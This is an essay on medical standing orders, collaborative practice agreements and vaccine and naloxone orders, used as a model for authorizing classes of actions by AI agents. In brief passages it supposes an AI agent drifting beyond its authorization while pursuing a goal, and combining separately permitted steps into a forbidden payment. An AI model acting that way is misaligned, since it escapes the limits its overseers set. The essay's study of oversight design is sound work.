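# Standing orders and delegated protocols as a model for authorizing classes of AI actions

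## What standing orders are, and why AI agents raise the same problem

A standing order is a written order, signed in advance, that lets named staff carry out a specified medical act for anyone who meets its criteria. For example, a nurse at a college clinic in New York can give a student a flu vaccine even if no physician is in the building or has examined the student. The nurse asks about earlier reactions to vaccines, explains the risks and benefits, gets consent, gives the injection and records it.

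Nurses do not ordinarily have the authority to decide that someone should receive a drug. According to the New York State Education Department (2024), which oversees nursing in the state, a registered nurse usually carries out treatment that a physician or another qualified practitioner has ordered for a specific patient after examining that patient. The flu vaccine is on a short list of exceptions. For vaccines, a physician or nurse practitioner may sign an order that names no patient, and the signer need not examine the recipients or have any treatment relationship with them. The nurse in the clinic therefore works on the authority of the signer, who decided, perhaps months earlier, that everyone of a certain description may have the vaccine, and the nurse only has to decide whether the student in the chair fits that description.

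The signer is called the delegator, and the nurse is called the delegate. The signer authorized all the injections that meet the written description as one class of actions.

### Four ways to authorize a medical act

In the simplest arrangement, a prescriber examines one patient, chooses the drug and dose, and enters an order under that patient's name. The prescriber is responsible for the choice, and the nurse is responsible for carrying it out competently. Another patient with the same illness needs a separate order.

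With a standing order, the prescriber decides on a rule instead, and much more must be written down. New York requires the order to include the signer's name, license number and signature, the vaccine with its dose and route, start and end dates, the group of people covered, and the nurses who may act, identified either by name or through their employer. The order also needs a protocol, the written steps and decision rules the nurse must follow for screening, counseling, consent, records and follow-up. The protocol cannot assign diagnosis to the nurse. If a confirmatory HIV test under a standing order comes back positive, the nurse must inform a prescriber and obtain an order for that specific patient before disclosing the result.

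Under the Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code*, a delegating physician "remains responsible" for the delegate's medical acts. Another section, republished by Public.Law as *Tex. Occ. Code Section 157.060*, limits this responsibility when the delegate is a physician assistant or advanced practice nurse. The physician is then not liable for the delegate's acts solely for having signed the standing order, unless the physician had reason to believe the delegate lacked the competency to perform the act.

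The Texas Medical Board's proposed rules also distinguish two kinds of standing order: a "standing delegation order", which lets staff act before a physician has seen the patient, and a "standing medical order", which guides care after an evaluation. The flu vaccine falls under the first. The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) summarizes the separate conditions for hospitals.

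A collaborative practice agreement gives the delegate more to decide. It is a written agreement in which a prescriber lets a pharmacist or other clinician start, change or stop treatment within set limits. Two examples in the Washington State Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission's *Guidance on Collaborative Drug Therapy Agreements* (2020) mark the difference from a standing order or plain protocol:

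- A pharmacist at a refill center receives a request for metformin, a diabetes drug. The protocol allows a refill of the same drug at the same dose if the patient's A1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels, is below 7 and the patient reports no side effects. The pharmacist applies the test without discretion, and the refill goes out under the physician's name.
- A patient who has taken the blood thinner warfarin for years runs out of refills. Under a collaborative agreement, the pharmacist orders blood work, weighs the results against the patient's condition, selects a new dose and signs the prescription in the pharmacist's own name.

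The commission determines which arrangement is in use by the name on the prescription. A pharmacist under a collaborative agreement prescribes under his or her own authority, and signing on the physician's behalf may be unprofessional conduct.

Signing a collaborative practice agreement shifts some, but not all, responsibility to the pharmacist. Under a definition in *Collaborative Practice Agreements and Pharmacists' Patient Care Services* (2013), a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), pharmacists "assume professional responsibility" for the work they do within the protocol. CDC's later guide, *Advancing Team-Based Care Through Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2017), warns that the prescriber also takes on added liability by signing. Washington State requires the agreement to identify the parties, the diseases and drugs involved, the kinds of decision the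 pharmacist may make, the criteria for making them, and a plan for reporting back. The agreement can last at most two years, and any modification counts as a new agreement. Names vary from state to state (the 2017 guide lists "standing order or protocol" as another term for a collaborative practice agreement), so a document's contents are a better guide to what it is than its title.

The last arrangement has no delegator. A legislature can give a profession independent authority by statute, as California has done for vaccines. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 4052.05*, a pharmacist may "independently initiate and administer" any vaccine that had a federal advisory committee's recommendation on January 1, 2025, to anyone aged three or older. The state health department can modify or supplement the list. The California Department of Public Health confirms that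 no physician's prescription is necessary. The pharmacist decides and answers for the decision. The documents involved are the statute, the pharmacist's own records and a report to the patient's primary care provider. California has not extended this independence to drug treatment in general. The broad power to start, adjust or stop drugs, which took effect in January 2026, depends on a collaborative practice agreement or, under set conditions, an order from the patient's prescriber, as the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Latest Information on Immunizations in California* explains.

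Independent authority is even rarer where drugs need close monitoring. Lane, Burchim and colleagues (2026), in *Scope of Practice Laws Affecting Team‐Based Heart Disease Care in Rural America*, compared the laws of eleven states and two federal health systems as of July 2024. Of these, only Idaho let pharmacists prescribe heart drugs without an agreement. They favor moving away from such agreements, which can be harder to set up in rural areas, where fewer physicians practice. One drawback of delegation is that a capable delegate can do nothing until a delegator signs.

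Britain has a variant called the patient group direction. As the health guidance body NICE defines it, the direction allows named, registered professionals to supply or administer a specified medicine to a pre-defined group of patients without a prescription. NICE says this is "not a form of prescribing". According to the British government's *Patient group directions* (2017), a pharmacist and either a doctor or a dentist must sign the direction, each professional who works under it must sign too, an appropriate organization must authorize it, and it should expire within three years.

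### Between approving every action and approving everything

An AI agent is an AI system that not only produces text but also takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Whoever deploys one has to decide which actions it may take without asking. Suppose a company has an agent rebook staff travel when a meeting is rescheduled.

The company could require per-action approval, in which a person approves each action before it happens. Every fare hold and message would then have to wait for review, which would use up much of the time the agent should have saved. People also tend to stop reading requests after approving a long run of harmless ones, a problem familiar from AI coding agents. Blanket permission would avoid the delay, but an agent with the company's payment card and no written limits could buy any ticket to any country at any price, with only its own judgment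 to restrain it.

Authorizing by class lies between the two. Armesto and Kolb (2026) work through this example in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Their agent may place a hold on a fare and draft a notification on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It still needs approval to buy the ticket. It must escalate, or hand the case to a person, if the trip is international, there is a visa risk or the fare increase exceeds the cap.

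Armesto and Kolb call the permitted region a "delegation envelope" and define it as a set. If $A$ contains every action open to the agent, the envelope is

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}.$$

An action $a$ must meet all four conditions: it must fit the task as the person meant it ($\sigma$), rest on admissible evidence ($\epsilon$), follow a permitted method ($\pi$) and fall within the agent's authority ($\iota$). Holding a cheap domestic fare that the agent found in a stale price list fails the evidence condition, even though the agent had the authority to hold it. Software often has to estimate whether the conditions hold, so a second version of the definition requires the probability that all four are met to reach a threshold, and the threshold never falls as the possible harm grows.

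The paper presents a conceptual framework and no data on whether agents stay inside such envelopes. Its central premise is that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. Medicine is a good place to examine that premise because Washington State has let pharmacists start and modify drug treatment under written protocols since 1979.

Medical practice also suggests that the same office can use class authorization for some actions and per-action approval for others. At the Washington refill center, the metformin refill needs no further approval from the physician. If the request is for a controlled substance (a drug under special legal restrictions because of its potential for abuse), the pharmacist works through the protocol, but the prescriber must still issue or authenticate that particular refill.

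The comparison fits less well when it comes to the delegate's qualifications. Medical orders can be fairly short because the delegate has a license and years of training. Under Texas law, an agreement delegating prescriptions to an advanced practice nurse or physician assistant need not describe the exact steps for each condition, and it should promote professional judgment in keeping with the delegate's education and experience. An AI agent has no comparable license, so either the written order has to specify more or some other form of assurance has to replace the license. Utah has already faced this problem in letting an AI system renew prescriptions.

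### Four questions for any delegated class

Delegating authority to nurses, pharmacists or AI agents raises the same four questions: how to define the class of authorized actions, how the delegator can withdraw authority, how to audit its use, and how the delegation can fail.

Scope means the conditions, exclusions and limits that decide whether an action falls inside the class. The metformin rule has a narrow, checkable scope because it specifies one drug, one dose, one laboratory value and one question to the patient. Other orders rely on a formulary, a list of the drugs the authorization covers, or on phrases such as "if appropriate", which leave the delegate to decide where the scope ends. The legal comparison by Lane and colleagues suggests how vague drafting can leave authority unclear. For registered nurses performing moderately complex tests such as electrocardiograms, the researchers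 could not tell from the law in 92% of jurisdictions whether the act was allowed. For paramedics and emergency medical technicians, only 3% of the combinations the researchers checked were unclear, largely because many jurisdictions had adopted detailed treatment protocols.

Authority can expire, as it does under New York's end dates, or be revoked early. The sample agreement in the CDC guide lets any signatory rescind it at any time, and lets a prescriber override it for one patient while it continues for the rest. The override is very useful because a delegator who could only cancel the whole agreement would hesitate to intervene over a single doubtful case. AI agents pose a further difficulty because an agent may be halfway through a task, with working passwords, when its authority ends.

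An audit is a review, after the fact, of actions taken under delegated authority, and it depends on written records. New York's protocols must provide for records of people who did not qualify or who refused, as well as those who received the service, so that a reviewer can check whether the nurse turned away the right people. An audit also requires someone to review the records. For delegated prescribing, Texas requires a plan that includes chart review and documented meetings at least once a month. The travel agent in Armesto and Kolb's example keeps its logs for 365 days, which preserves the evidence but is not by itself an audit.

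Failures can start with the order or with the delegate. Vaccine recommendations change, so Immunize.org's *Using Standing Orders for Administering Vaccines* (2023) advises reviewing orders periodically; a nurse who follows an outdated order perfectly may still give the wrong vaccine. The Washington commission describes a hypothetical pharmacist who has a valid agreement but goes beyond it. The pharmacist meets a patient with nausea and abdominal pain, examines the patient, orders tests, works toward a diagnosis and prescribes a drug that the agreement does not list. Even if the pharmacist means well, the law treats this as practice beyond the license. An AI agent pursuing a goal could drift beyond its authorization in much the same way.

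An agent can also fail by combining steps that are each within scope. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both in the same transaction. An agent that checked each action separately against its list of permissions would find both steps permitted and make the forbidden payment.

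## The federal rule on standing orders in US hospitals

A hospital patient usually has a physician already, and the question is what a nurse may start before that physician has seen the patient or answered a call. The federal rule on this is in one paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3). It is part of the conditions of participation, which a hospital must meet to receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public insurance programs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs both programs, writes these conditions. State surveyors inspect hospitals for compliance, unless a hospital chooses review by an approved private accreditor such as the Joint Commission.

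The paragraph lets hospitals use standing orders, order sets and protocols only if they meet four conditions, but it does not define any of those terms. When commenters asked for definitions, CMS (2012) replied in the final rule that hospitals had no agreed meaning for "standing order", so it had set criteria instead. Under the agency's guidance for surveyors (tag A-0457), whether the rule applies depends on who starts the treatment, whatever the hospital calls the document. A menu from which a physician builds an order for one patient falls outside the rule, because no treatment starts until the physician chooses it. If the same menu contains a protocol that lets nurses replace a patient's potassium on their own initiative, that protocol must meet all four conditions before it goes on the menu.

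### The four conditions

The first condition is that the medical staff, the nursing leadership and the pharmacy leadership must review and approve an order before anyone uses it. This guards against orders that look sound to the physicians who wrote them but require too much of the people who carry them out. CMS's *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008), a memo to state survey agencies, warned that patients could be harmed if hospitals routinely expected nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice, meaning the acts their license allows. Nursing leaders are well placed to spot such expectations, and pharmacists are well placed to spot doses or drug combinations that will cause problems on the ward.

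Second, the hospital must demonstrate that the order is consistent with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines. This matters because a mistake in a standing order can harm every patient who meets its criteria, not just one physician's patients. The hospital need not copy a national template, and often none exists, but it must be able to show a surveyor the basis for each order's content.

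The third condition, regular review by the same three groups, deals with orders that have gone out of date since the hospital approved them. Under the guidance, an annual review is enough, but the hospital also needs a way to update an order promptly if clinical guidelines change between reviews. Reviewers must also look for preventable harm to patients from the order's use, excluding harm that the patient's illness would probably have caused anyway. They must check whether staff have been following the protocol and, if not, decide whether to rewrite it or retrain the staff. The hospital's quality improvement office may prepare the review, but the medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must read it and act on it.

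Under the fourth condition, the order must appear in the patient's record with a date and time. Staff add it when they start the order or as soon as possible afterward. The practitioner who gave the order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must promptly authenticate it by signing it or using an electronic equivalent. Otherwise, a patient could receive treatment without the responsible physician ever learning about it. If the order was not medically necessary for this patient, the physician can modify it, cancel it or decline to authenticate it, and the record must show that decision.

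Guidance attached to the 2008 memo bars physicians from authenticating an entry they cannot review, such as one that has not yet been transcribed. It also bars hospitals from treating a physician's failure to object within a set period as a signature.

Vaccines against influenza and pneumococcal disease are exempt from the signature requirement. Hospital staff may give them under a physician-approved policy after checking for contraindications (reasons the patient should not have the vaccine). For everything else, a standing order lets staff act first, but a physician must still review and sign the order afterward. Under the same rule, an AI agent could act without waiting, but reviewing its actions would take a lot of time, because a person would have to look at every case and an agent may act far more often than a nurse does.

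### The 2012 reform

Hospitals used standing orders for many years before the federal rule allowed them in general terms. The older rule required a practitioner responsible for the patient to document and sign an order for any drug, with an explicit exception only for the influenza and pneumococcal vaccines. It left unclear whether a nurse could act before the order was signed.

In February and April 2008 CMS circulated advance guidance with a note saying that staff needed an order from a practitioner responsible for the patient before starting a protocol, even one the medical staff had approved. Taken literally, the note would have seriously hindered rapid response teams, groups of staff with critical care skills who come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary unit starts to deteriorate. Their protocols exist so that they can act without waiting for an order. CMS withdrew the note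 that October, explaining that it might cause confusion about what such teams could do, and added that the timing of paperwork should not delay emergency care. The withdrawal memo promised talks with the profession about definitions and good practice, but it did not change the regulation.

CMS (2011) then proposed to write the permission and its conditions into the regulation, and the final rule took effect on July 16, 2012. The change was part of a government-wide effort to cut regulatory burden. CMS estimated that standing orders would save hospitals $90 million a year, out of about $940 million for all the hospital reforms in the package. CMS based these forecasts on input from stakeholders and its own experience, and acknowledged that much would depend on how hospitals chose to staff and manage their work.

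The package drew about 1,729 comments. About 1,100 came from a letter campaign by anesthesiologists, who objected to what they saw as an effort to replace physicians with nurses. Most comments on standing orders were favorable, and the criticism was more specific.

The American Nurses Association (ANA, 2012) objected to two phrases in the proposal. The proposal had the medical staff approve and review orders "in consultation with" nursing and pharmacy leaders, which would have let physicians hear objections and proceed anyway. CMS agreed that all three groups should be full partners and deleted the phrase. ANA also feared that readers would take "authenticated promptly in the patient's medical record" to mean that a physician must write a separate standing order for each patient, which would defeat the purpose of standing orders. CMS kept the phrase but explained that the record need only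 include the standing order that staff used and a signature referring to it, and ANA accepted this explanation.

Another commenter opposed standing orders altogether, arguing that staff who carried out pre-printed orders in good faith, without an order from a physician, could expose themselves and the hospital to legal liability. CMS replied that liability was outside the scope of the rule, that hospitals had used standing orders for years, and that a hospital worried about the risk was free not to use them.

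In the same reply, CMS states that "there must be an initiating order" from an authorized practitioner before anyone uses a standing order for a particular patient, which is hard to reconcile with the reform. Read strictly, this statement restores the note that CMS had withdrawn in 2008. Yet a few lines later, the agency repeats that it expects hospital policies to cover how "authorized staff" initiate standing orders.

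### When a nurse may start before the physician

The December 2013 guidance for surveyors supports the permissive reading. It describes nurses starting treatment with no earlier order for that patient and applies the four conditions to this practice. This is also the better reading of the regulation, because the text requires a prompt signature but does not mention an order beforehand.

A nurse may start a standing order before a physician approves it for the patient only if the hospital's policy allows it and the protocol states specific criteria that the patient meets, such as a clinical situation, a condition or a diagnosis. The treatment must also be medically appropriate for that patient, and starting the order must not require a clinical decision outside the nurse's scope of practice. Resident physicians do not need specific criteria because they are already physicians, although state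 law or the hospital may restrict them.

Hospitals typically use standing orders in an emergency, or in a well-established course of treatment, when getting an order first is not practicable. For example, if a patient comes to the emergency department with symptoms that suggest a heart attack, and the hospital has an approved protocol for those symptoms, the triage nurse can begin the screening and stabilizing treatment it lists and enter the order in the record. CMS (2011) expected the emergency physician to sign that order together with the later orders from the same visit. The hospital must still have qualified medical personnel complete the screening that federal emergency care law requires.

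The guidance also gives as examples acute asthma and stroke in the emergency department, recovery areas after surgery, and certain immunizations for newborns. The evidence for these uses is uneven. In its proposal, CMS conceded that much of the research on hospital standing orders covered only limited and focused use by rapid response teams. For the other areas, it reported that a literature search had found "some efficacy". The general permission therefore went further than the research on standing orders, and the rule compensates by requiring each hospital to justify the content of each order.

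Surveyors check the written order and then how staff use it. They ask the medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders how the hospital develops and monitors its orders, and request an example with its supporting file: the guidelines behind it, proof that all three groups took part, the protocol, the process for signing, staff training records and past reviews. They then visit units such as the emergency department or labor and delivery and ask staff to describe a typical case and what they would do. Comparing the staff's answers with the written protocol can show that a unit's practice has drifted from the order without anyone deciding to change it.

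Finally, surveyors sample records in which a nurse started a standing order and verify that staff documented the order and a responsible practitioner authenticated it. This check does not establish that the patient met the order's criteria, which is left to the physician who signs and to the hospital's periodic review.

### Restraint and seclusion

Hospitals may never use a standing order to restrain or seclude a patient. This ban is in a separate section of the regulations, on patients' rights. It also covers orders "on an as needed basis", which a physician writes for one named patient and staff decide when to carry out (eCFR's *Condition of participation*, the government's online edition as of July 2026). Restraint includes holding a patient down, using a device that limits movement, and giving a drug to control behavior or restrict movement when the drug is not standard treatment for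 the patient's condition. Seclusion means confining a patient alone, against their will, in a room they cannot leave.

The regulation doesn't explain the ban, but the requirements around it make the reasons fairly clear. Patients have a right to be free from restraint that staff impose for coercion, discipline, convenience or retaliation. The stated focus of the rule that set out these protections (Federal Register, 2006) is patient safety and protection from abuse. A standing order would let staff who might find restraint convenient decide when to use it, and the physician would sign after they had already restrained the patient.

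Restraint must also meet tests that staff cannot apply in advance. They may use it only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, only after determining that less restrictive measures would not work, and only in the least restrictive form that will work. It must end as early as possible, whatever duration the order specifies. For violent or self-destructive behavior, an order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two for a patient aged 9 to 17 and one for a younger child. Practitioners can renew it for up to 24 hours in total, after which a practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order. Someone must also evaluate the patient face to face within an hour of the start. A specially trained registered nurse may do this evaluation, but the regulation does not allow nurses to authorize restraint under a standing order.

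In effect, federal rules sort hospital acts by how much individual attention each needs from a physician. A flu shot needs none, a potassium protocol started by a nurse needs a signature afterward, and restraint needs an order for that patient on that occasion. An organization could sort an AI agent's actions the same way. The ban on standing orders for restraint suggests that an action should need individual approval if it overrides someone's will, or if a person must weigh the alternatives in the particular case before the action can be justified.

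### What the rule leaves open

The four conditions have not changed since 2012. CustomsMobile's *Condition of participation*, a copy of the federal text checked in February 2026, has the same wording, and amendments to the section in 2019 and 2020 did not change it. In November 2026 CMS proposed another round of cuts to hospital requirements, which covers 21 types of provider and supplier according to Cedar News' *CMS Proposes Rolling Back Hospital and Nursing Home Requirements* (2026). The hospital provisions listed for repeal in Gayed's *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year* (2026) concern staff training and obstetric care.

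CMS warned in 2012 that some insurers, including Medicare, might not pay for services that staff provide under a standing order. Medicare may pay only for services that a physician ordered, or that someone ordered incident to a physician's services. A hospital can therefore follow CMS's rules on standing orders and still go unpaid under its payment rules, which gives the hospital a reason to keep asking for individual orders even where a standing order would be safe.

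The rule also sets no fixed deadline for the signature. The same reform abolished a 48-hour limit for authenticating verbal orders, and one commenter asked who would catch errors without it. CMS answered that most commenters had found the limit burdensome with no matching gain in safety. It kept the word "promptly" and left the deadline to state law and hospital policy. Standing orders also do not expire under the federal rule, unlike New York's vaccine orders. A surveyor can cite a hospital for skipping a review, but the order stays in effect.

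State law can narrow the federal permission. The practitioner who signs the order must act within state scope-of-practice law, and CMS noted that some states limit whose orders a registered nurse may carry out. An order that meets all four federal conditions may therefore still be unusable in a particular state, and a hospital system operating in several states may need several versions. State law also determines who is liable if a patient is harmed.

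The rule covers electronic standing orders, but the guidance assumes that a nurse or other staff member will start them and does not address software that starts an order itself. It also assumes that every patient has a responsible practitioner who can sign the order afterward, an assumption that does not hold for standing orders covering people no physician has ever seen.

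## Standing orders for vaccines and naloxone

Public health departments write standing orders for people who may have no physician. At a town flu clinic, no physician reviews each case afterward, so the order has to specify nearly everything in advance.

### A flu vaccine order, part by part

On November 13, 2025, the physician Robert Goldstein signed the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Standing Order for Local Board of Health Administration of Influenza Vaccine*, which covers flu clinics run by every town and city health board in the state. The order applies to employees, contractors and volunteers under a health board's control, provided the law already allows them to give flu vaccine. It doesn't name them individually.

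The order recommends a yearly vaccine for everyone aged six months or older, so almost anyone is eligible. The rules for the number of doses and the choice of product are more complicated. A child under nine needs a second dose at least four weeks after the first, unless the child has had two doses in earlier years. A child whose history is unknown also needs two doses. People aged 65 or older should preferably get one of three vaccine types, but if the clinic has none of them, the nurse can give any other vaccine suitable for their age. These fallbacks let the nurse handle two common problems, a missing record and an out-of-stock vaccine, without looking for a physician.

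For injected vaccines, the order lists only a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose or to an ingredient as a contraindication. The list is much longer for the nasal spray, which contains live weakened virus. It includes pregnancy, an age of 50 or more, a weakened immune system, and recent use of certain antiviral drugs, with a separate cutoff for each drug, from 48 hours to 17 days. The order also states that an egg allergy is not a reason to withhold the vaccine, which helps prevent a cautious nurse from turning away someone who qualifies.

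A separate list of "precautions" includes moderate or severe illness and a history of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, soon after an earlier flu shot. The order has no instructions for handling these. A trained nurse knows to weigh the risk or ask a physician, but an AI agent working from the same text would need an explicit instruction, such as to escalate the case.

The doses take up nearly half the document, in 13 entries that each list a product, an age range and a volume. The nurse must first check that the label reads "2025-2026 Formula". In the entry for the vaccine Fluad, the directions for transplant recipients mistakenly name a different vaccine, Fluzone High-Dose. This is probably harmless, since the order accepts either type for these patients at the same volume. But a mistake in an age limit or a dose would have gone to every health board in the state.

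The last steps of the Massachusetts order are only headings: document the vaccination, be prepared for medical emergencies, and report adverse events to the federal database of suspected vaccine reactions. The order leaves the details to the local boards. Fuller orders require, for example, that the record include the vaccine's lot number and the injection site. They also require a written emergency protocol, with drugs and equipment within reach.

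The order ends with Goldstein's signature and license number. Unlike New York's vaccine orders, it has no expiry date, but the label check limits it in much the same way, because the order authorizes nothing once that season's vaccine is gone. It has no procedure for the state to revoke it early or for anyone to audit the clinics' records.

### The evidence on vaccination rates

Standing orders raise vaccination rates, although the better-controlled studies find smaller gains. *Increasing Appropriate Vaccination* (2015) reviewed 35 studies for the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel that assesses public health programs. In the 27 studies that measured the change comparably, vaccination rates rose by a median of 24 percentage points, but many of those programs combined standing orders with other measures. In nine studies of standing orders alone, the median increase was 16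 points, and the middle half of results ranged from 9 to 29.

ReachMD's *Standing Orders Boost Vaccine Uptake In Systematic Review* (2026) summarizes a newer review that found 56 eligible studies. Only eight tested standing orders alone against a comparison group, and only one of those was a randomized trial. The median gain across the eight was 13 points, with a middle range of 2 to 20. Because vaccination rates can rise for other reasons, such as a bad flu season, the comparison groups make this figure the most reliable of the three. It is still a large effect for a change that is mostly paperwork. The task force put the median cost at $29 per additional person vaccinated.

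Standing orders do not get every eligible patient vaccinated. The Community Guide, which publishes the task force's evidence, describes a 2004 program at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, that let nurses assess inpatients and give the pneumococcal vaccine under standing orders. Before the program, none of 338 eligible patients in the sample got the vaccine during their stay; afterward, 44 of 286 did (about 15%). In another program, at three hospitals, some staff were reluctant to vaccinate without a physician's order even though they had the authority, and some attending physicians resisted having their patients vaccinated in the hospital. Results also vary between clinics. *Improving Vaccine Coverage Among Older Adults and High-Risk Patients* describes a Minnesota study in which pneumococcal coverage among younger adults rose from 24% to 60% at one site and from 10% to 23% at another, while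 2 of the study's 13 measurements fell.

The task force found no evidence of harm. This is reassuring about flu and pneumococcal vaccines, which account for most of the research, but it is weak evidence that standing orders are safe for acts with more contraindications or worse consequences. The task force asked for more studies of other vaccines.

### Naloxone: one signature for a whole state

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose. A friend or relative of the person who will need it often collects it from the pharmacy, so there may be no patient for a physician to examine. Massachusetts had dealt with this since 2006 through a community program whose medical director was the single prescriber for everyone who received the drug. Extending the program to pharmacies required a new legal instrument because, according to *Orienting patients to greater opioid safety*, the state's rules on collaborative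 practice agreements let pharmacists dispense only to the prescriber's established patients. After the governor declared a public health emergency in March 2014, regulators authorized pharmacists to dispense naloxone under a standing order signed by a physician.

*Naloxone Accessibility Under the State Standing Order Across Mississippi* reports that 47 states have express standing orders for naloxone. Under a statewide order, one official may authorize sales at hundreds of pharmacies to people the official will never meet or hear about. This is easier to justify for naloxone than for most drugs. According to *Accessibility of Naloxone in Pharmacies Registered Under the Illinois Standing Order*, multiple studies have shown that people with no formal medical training can use it effectively. A physician's examination would therefore add little, while a delay could be fatal.

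*Association Between a State Law Allowing Pharmacists to Dispense Naloxone* examined an Ohio law that lets pharmacists dispense the drug under a physician-approved protocol. After the law changed, the number of naloxone orders dispensed rose by 2,328%, a percentage that is so large partly because there had been few orders before. The monthly rate per county rose by 4% among Medicaid patients and 3% at Kroger, a pharmacy chain.

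The link between naloxone standing orders and fewer deaths is harder to establish. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* followed all 351 municipalities in Massachusetts using an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. Opioid death rates fell over time in places where pharmacies adopted the standing order, relative to places where they did not. Every municipality was under the same state law, so differences in state law cannot explain the result. But pharmacies did not adopt the order at random, and those that adopted it may have been in towns that were doing more about overdoses in other ways.

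Some states gave pharmacists direct authority to supply naloxone without a standing order. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) compared the two approaches across states and found fewer fatal overdoses after states granted direct authority, but no clear reduction under weaker laws such as those permitting standing orders. If that difference is real, requiring a signed order may itself be an obstacle, because a pharmacy has to know that the order exists and, in some states, register to use it.

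This result should be read with caution. States tend to pass several naloxone laws together. *Association of Naloxone Coprescription Laws With Naloxone Prescription Dispensing* had to combine standing-order laws with third-party prescribing laws, which let a prescriber write for a relative or friend, because in most states the two took effect within a few months of each other. A state that grants pharmacists direct authority may also be spending more on treatment or policing drugs differently. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites population studies linking naloxone access laws in general to 9–14% fewer overdose deaths, but concludes that very little is known about how the structure of the laws affects outcomes.

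The type of law can also be a poor guide to what happens in pharmacies. Pennsylvania has had a statewide standing order since August 2015. *Availability and Cost of Naloxone Nasal Spray at Pharmacies in Philadelphia* recounts research in the state from late 2016 and early 2017, which found that many pharmacists did not know about the order, particularly in independent pharmacies. A comparison between states can show that deaths fell further under one type of law, but not whether the cause was the law's form, its publicity or the number of pharmacies that stocked naloxone. A state that moved from a standing order to direct authority and changed nothing else would provide a better test.

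### The 2025 disruption

The Massachusetts flu order lists its own criteria, but many state laws and orders refer to the recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the CDC. *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law*, from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, found references to ACIP in the laws or regulations of 49 states. Some concern school requirements or insurance, and others determine which vaccines a pharmacist may give or what a standing order may cover. By January 2025, every state let pharmacists give any vaccine that ACIP and the CDC recommended, according to Drug Topics' *An Update on State Level Authority on Pharmacy Immunization*.

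A legislature that lists vaccines by name must amend the list whenever a new one arrives, while a law that refers to ACIP's recommendations stays current without amendment. Brooklyn Morgan of the National Alliance of State Pharmacy Associations told Scientific American, in *What State-by-State Rules Mean for Your COVID Shot*, that people in the field had considered referring to ACIP one of the best ways to keep pharmacists' authority up to date with science.

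In 2025 the recommendations became unstable. The health policy research group KFF describes the events in *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* (2025). On May 27, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the government would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and began appointing his own. On August 27 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved that season's COVID-19 vaccines only for people aged 65 or older and younger people at high risk.

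The vaccines were then available, but ACIP had made no recommendation about them and was not due to meet until September 18. In states that tied pharmacists' authority to such a recommendation, the authority did not extend to the new vaccines, even though nobody had revoked it. New York was one of these states. HMP Global Learning Network's *New York Executive Order Expands Pharmacist Authority for COVID-19 Vaccination* explains that the state's standing orders for vaccination normally follow ACIP. In Oregon, people had trouble getting the vaccine at pharmacies without a prescription, and many physicians were reluctant to write one. Pharmacies had given nearly 90% of COVID-19 vaccines the season before, so this affected many people.

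Counts of the affected states differ. Scientific American reported in mid-September that people in seven states needed a prescription because those states required ACIP's approval. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported that pharmacies in Massachusetts, Nevada and New Mexico could not vaccinate anyone outside the FDA's approved groups, even with a prescription, and that access in about 16 other states depended on age and a prescription. The counts differ partly because some states tie pharmacists' authority to FDA approval and others to ACIP, as Pharmacy Times (2025) points out. States were also rewriting their rules from week to week.

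ACIP voted on September 19 to replace its general COVID-19 vaccine recommendation for adults with "shared clinical decision-making", under which a health care provider assesses each person before deciding. A standing order that simply adopted the committee's recommendations could now require the nurse or pharmacist to make the individual judgment that standing orders are meant to avoid.

### How the states responded

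KFF counted 26 states that had acted by September 22, 2025, to let pharmacists give COVID-19 vaccines without a prescription. Twenty-three of them had Democratic governors. The states used several legal methods.

Some states issued a new authorization that did not depend on ACIP. New York's governor signed an executive order on September 5. Minnesota's governor directed the state epidemiologist to write a standing order, and state officials confirmed that it would apply regardless of what ACIP recommended, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *States taking action on vaccine access*. Colorado's governor also called for a standing order, according to CIDRAP's *Three states take steps to ensure COVID vaccine access*.

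Others still relied on an outside body, but chose a different one. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board voted to accept guidance from medical societies. *Governors and state boards of pharmacy act in response to ACIP uncertainty* (2025), from the independent pharmacies' association NCPA, describes emergency rules in Colorado that cited the societies of pediatricians and obstetricians. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue recommendations. KFF counted 22 states that named a non-federal source in place of the federal recommendations or alongside them. Individual protocols soon changed too. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Inactivated Influenza Vaccine (IIV) protocol for 9 years and older* (2025), a template for nurses, bases its criteria on the recommendations of pediatricians and family physicians.

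Maryland law authorizes pharmacists to vaccinate under a protocol based on ACIP's recommendations as they stood on December 31, 2024, or at a later date to account for newly recommended vaccines, according to ASTHO's *States Seek Policy Guidance Beyond ACIP Vaccine Recommendations*. California's statute on independent vaccination works in much the same way, with a cutoff of January 1, 2025. Under both laws, newly recommended vaccines can join the authorized class, and vaccines already in it stay authorized if their recommendation is later withdrawn.

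Massachusetts's standing order for flu vaccines contains its own criteria. In July 2025 the federal government adopted an ACIP vote against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative used in multi-dose vials, but the state's order from that November still lists multi-dose vials of three flu vaccines. An order that authorized "flu vaccines recommended by ACIP" would have stopped covering them without anyone in Massachusetts making a decision.

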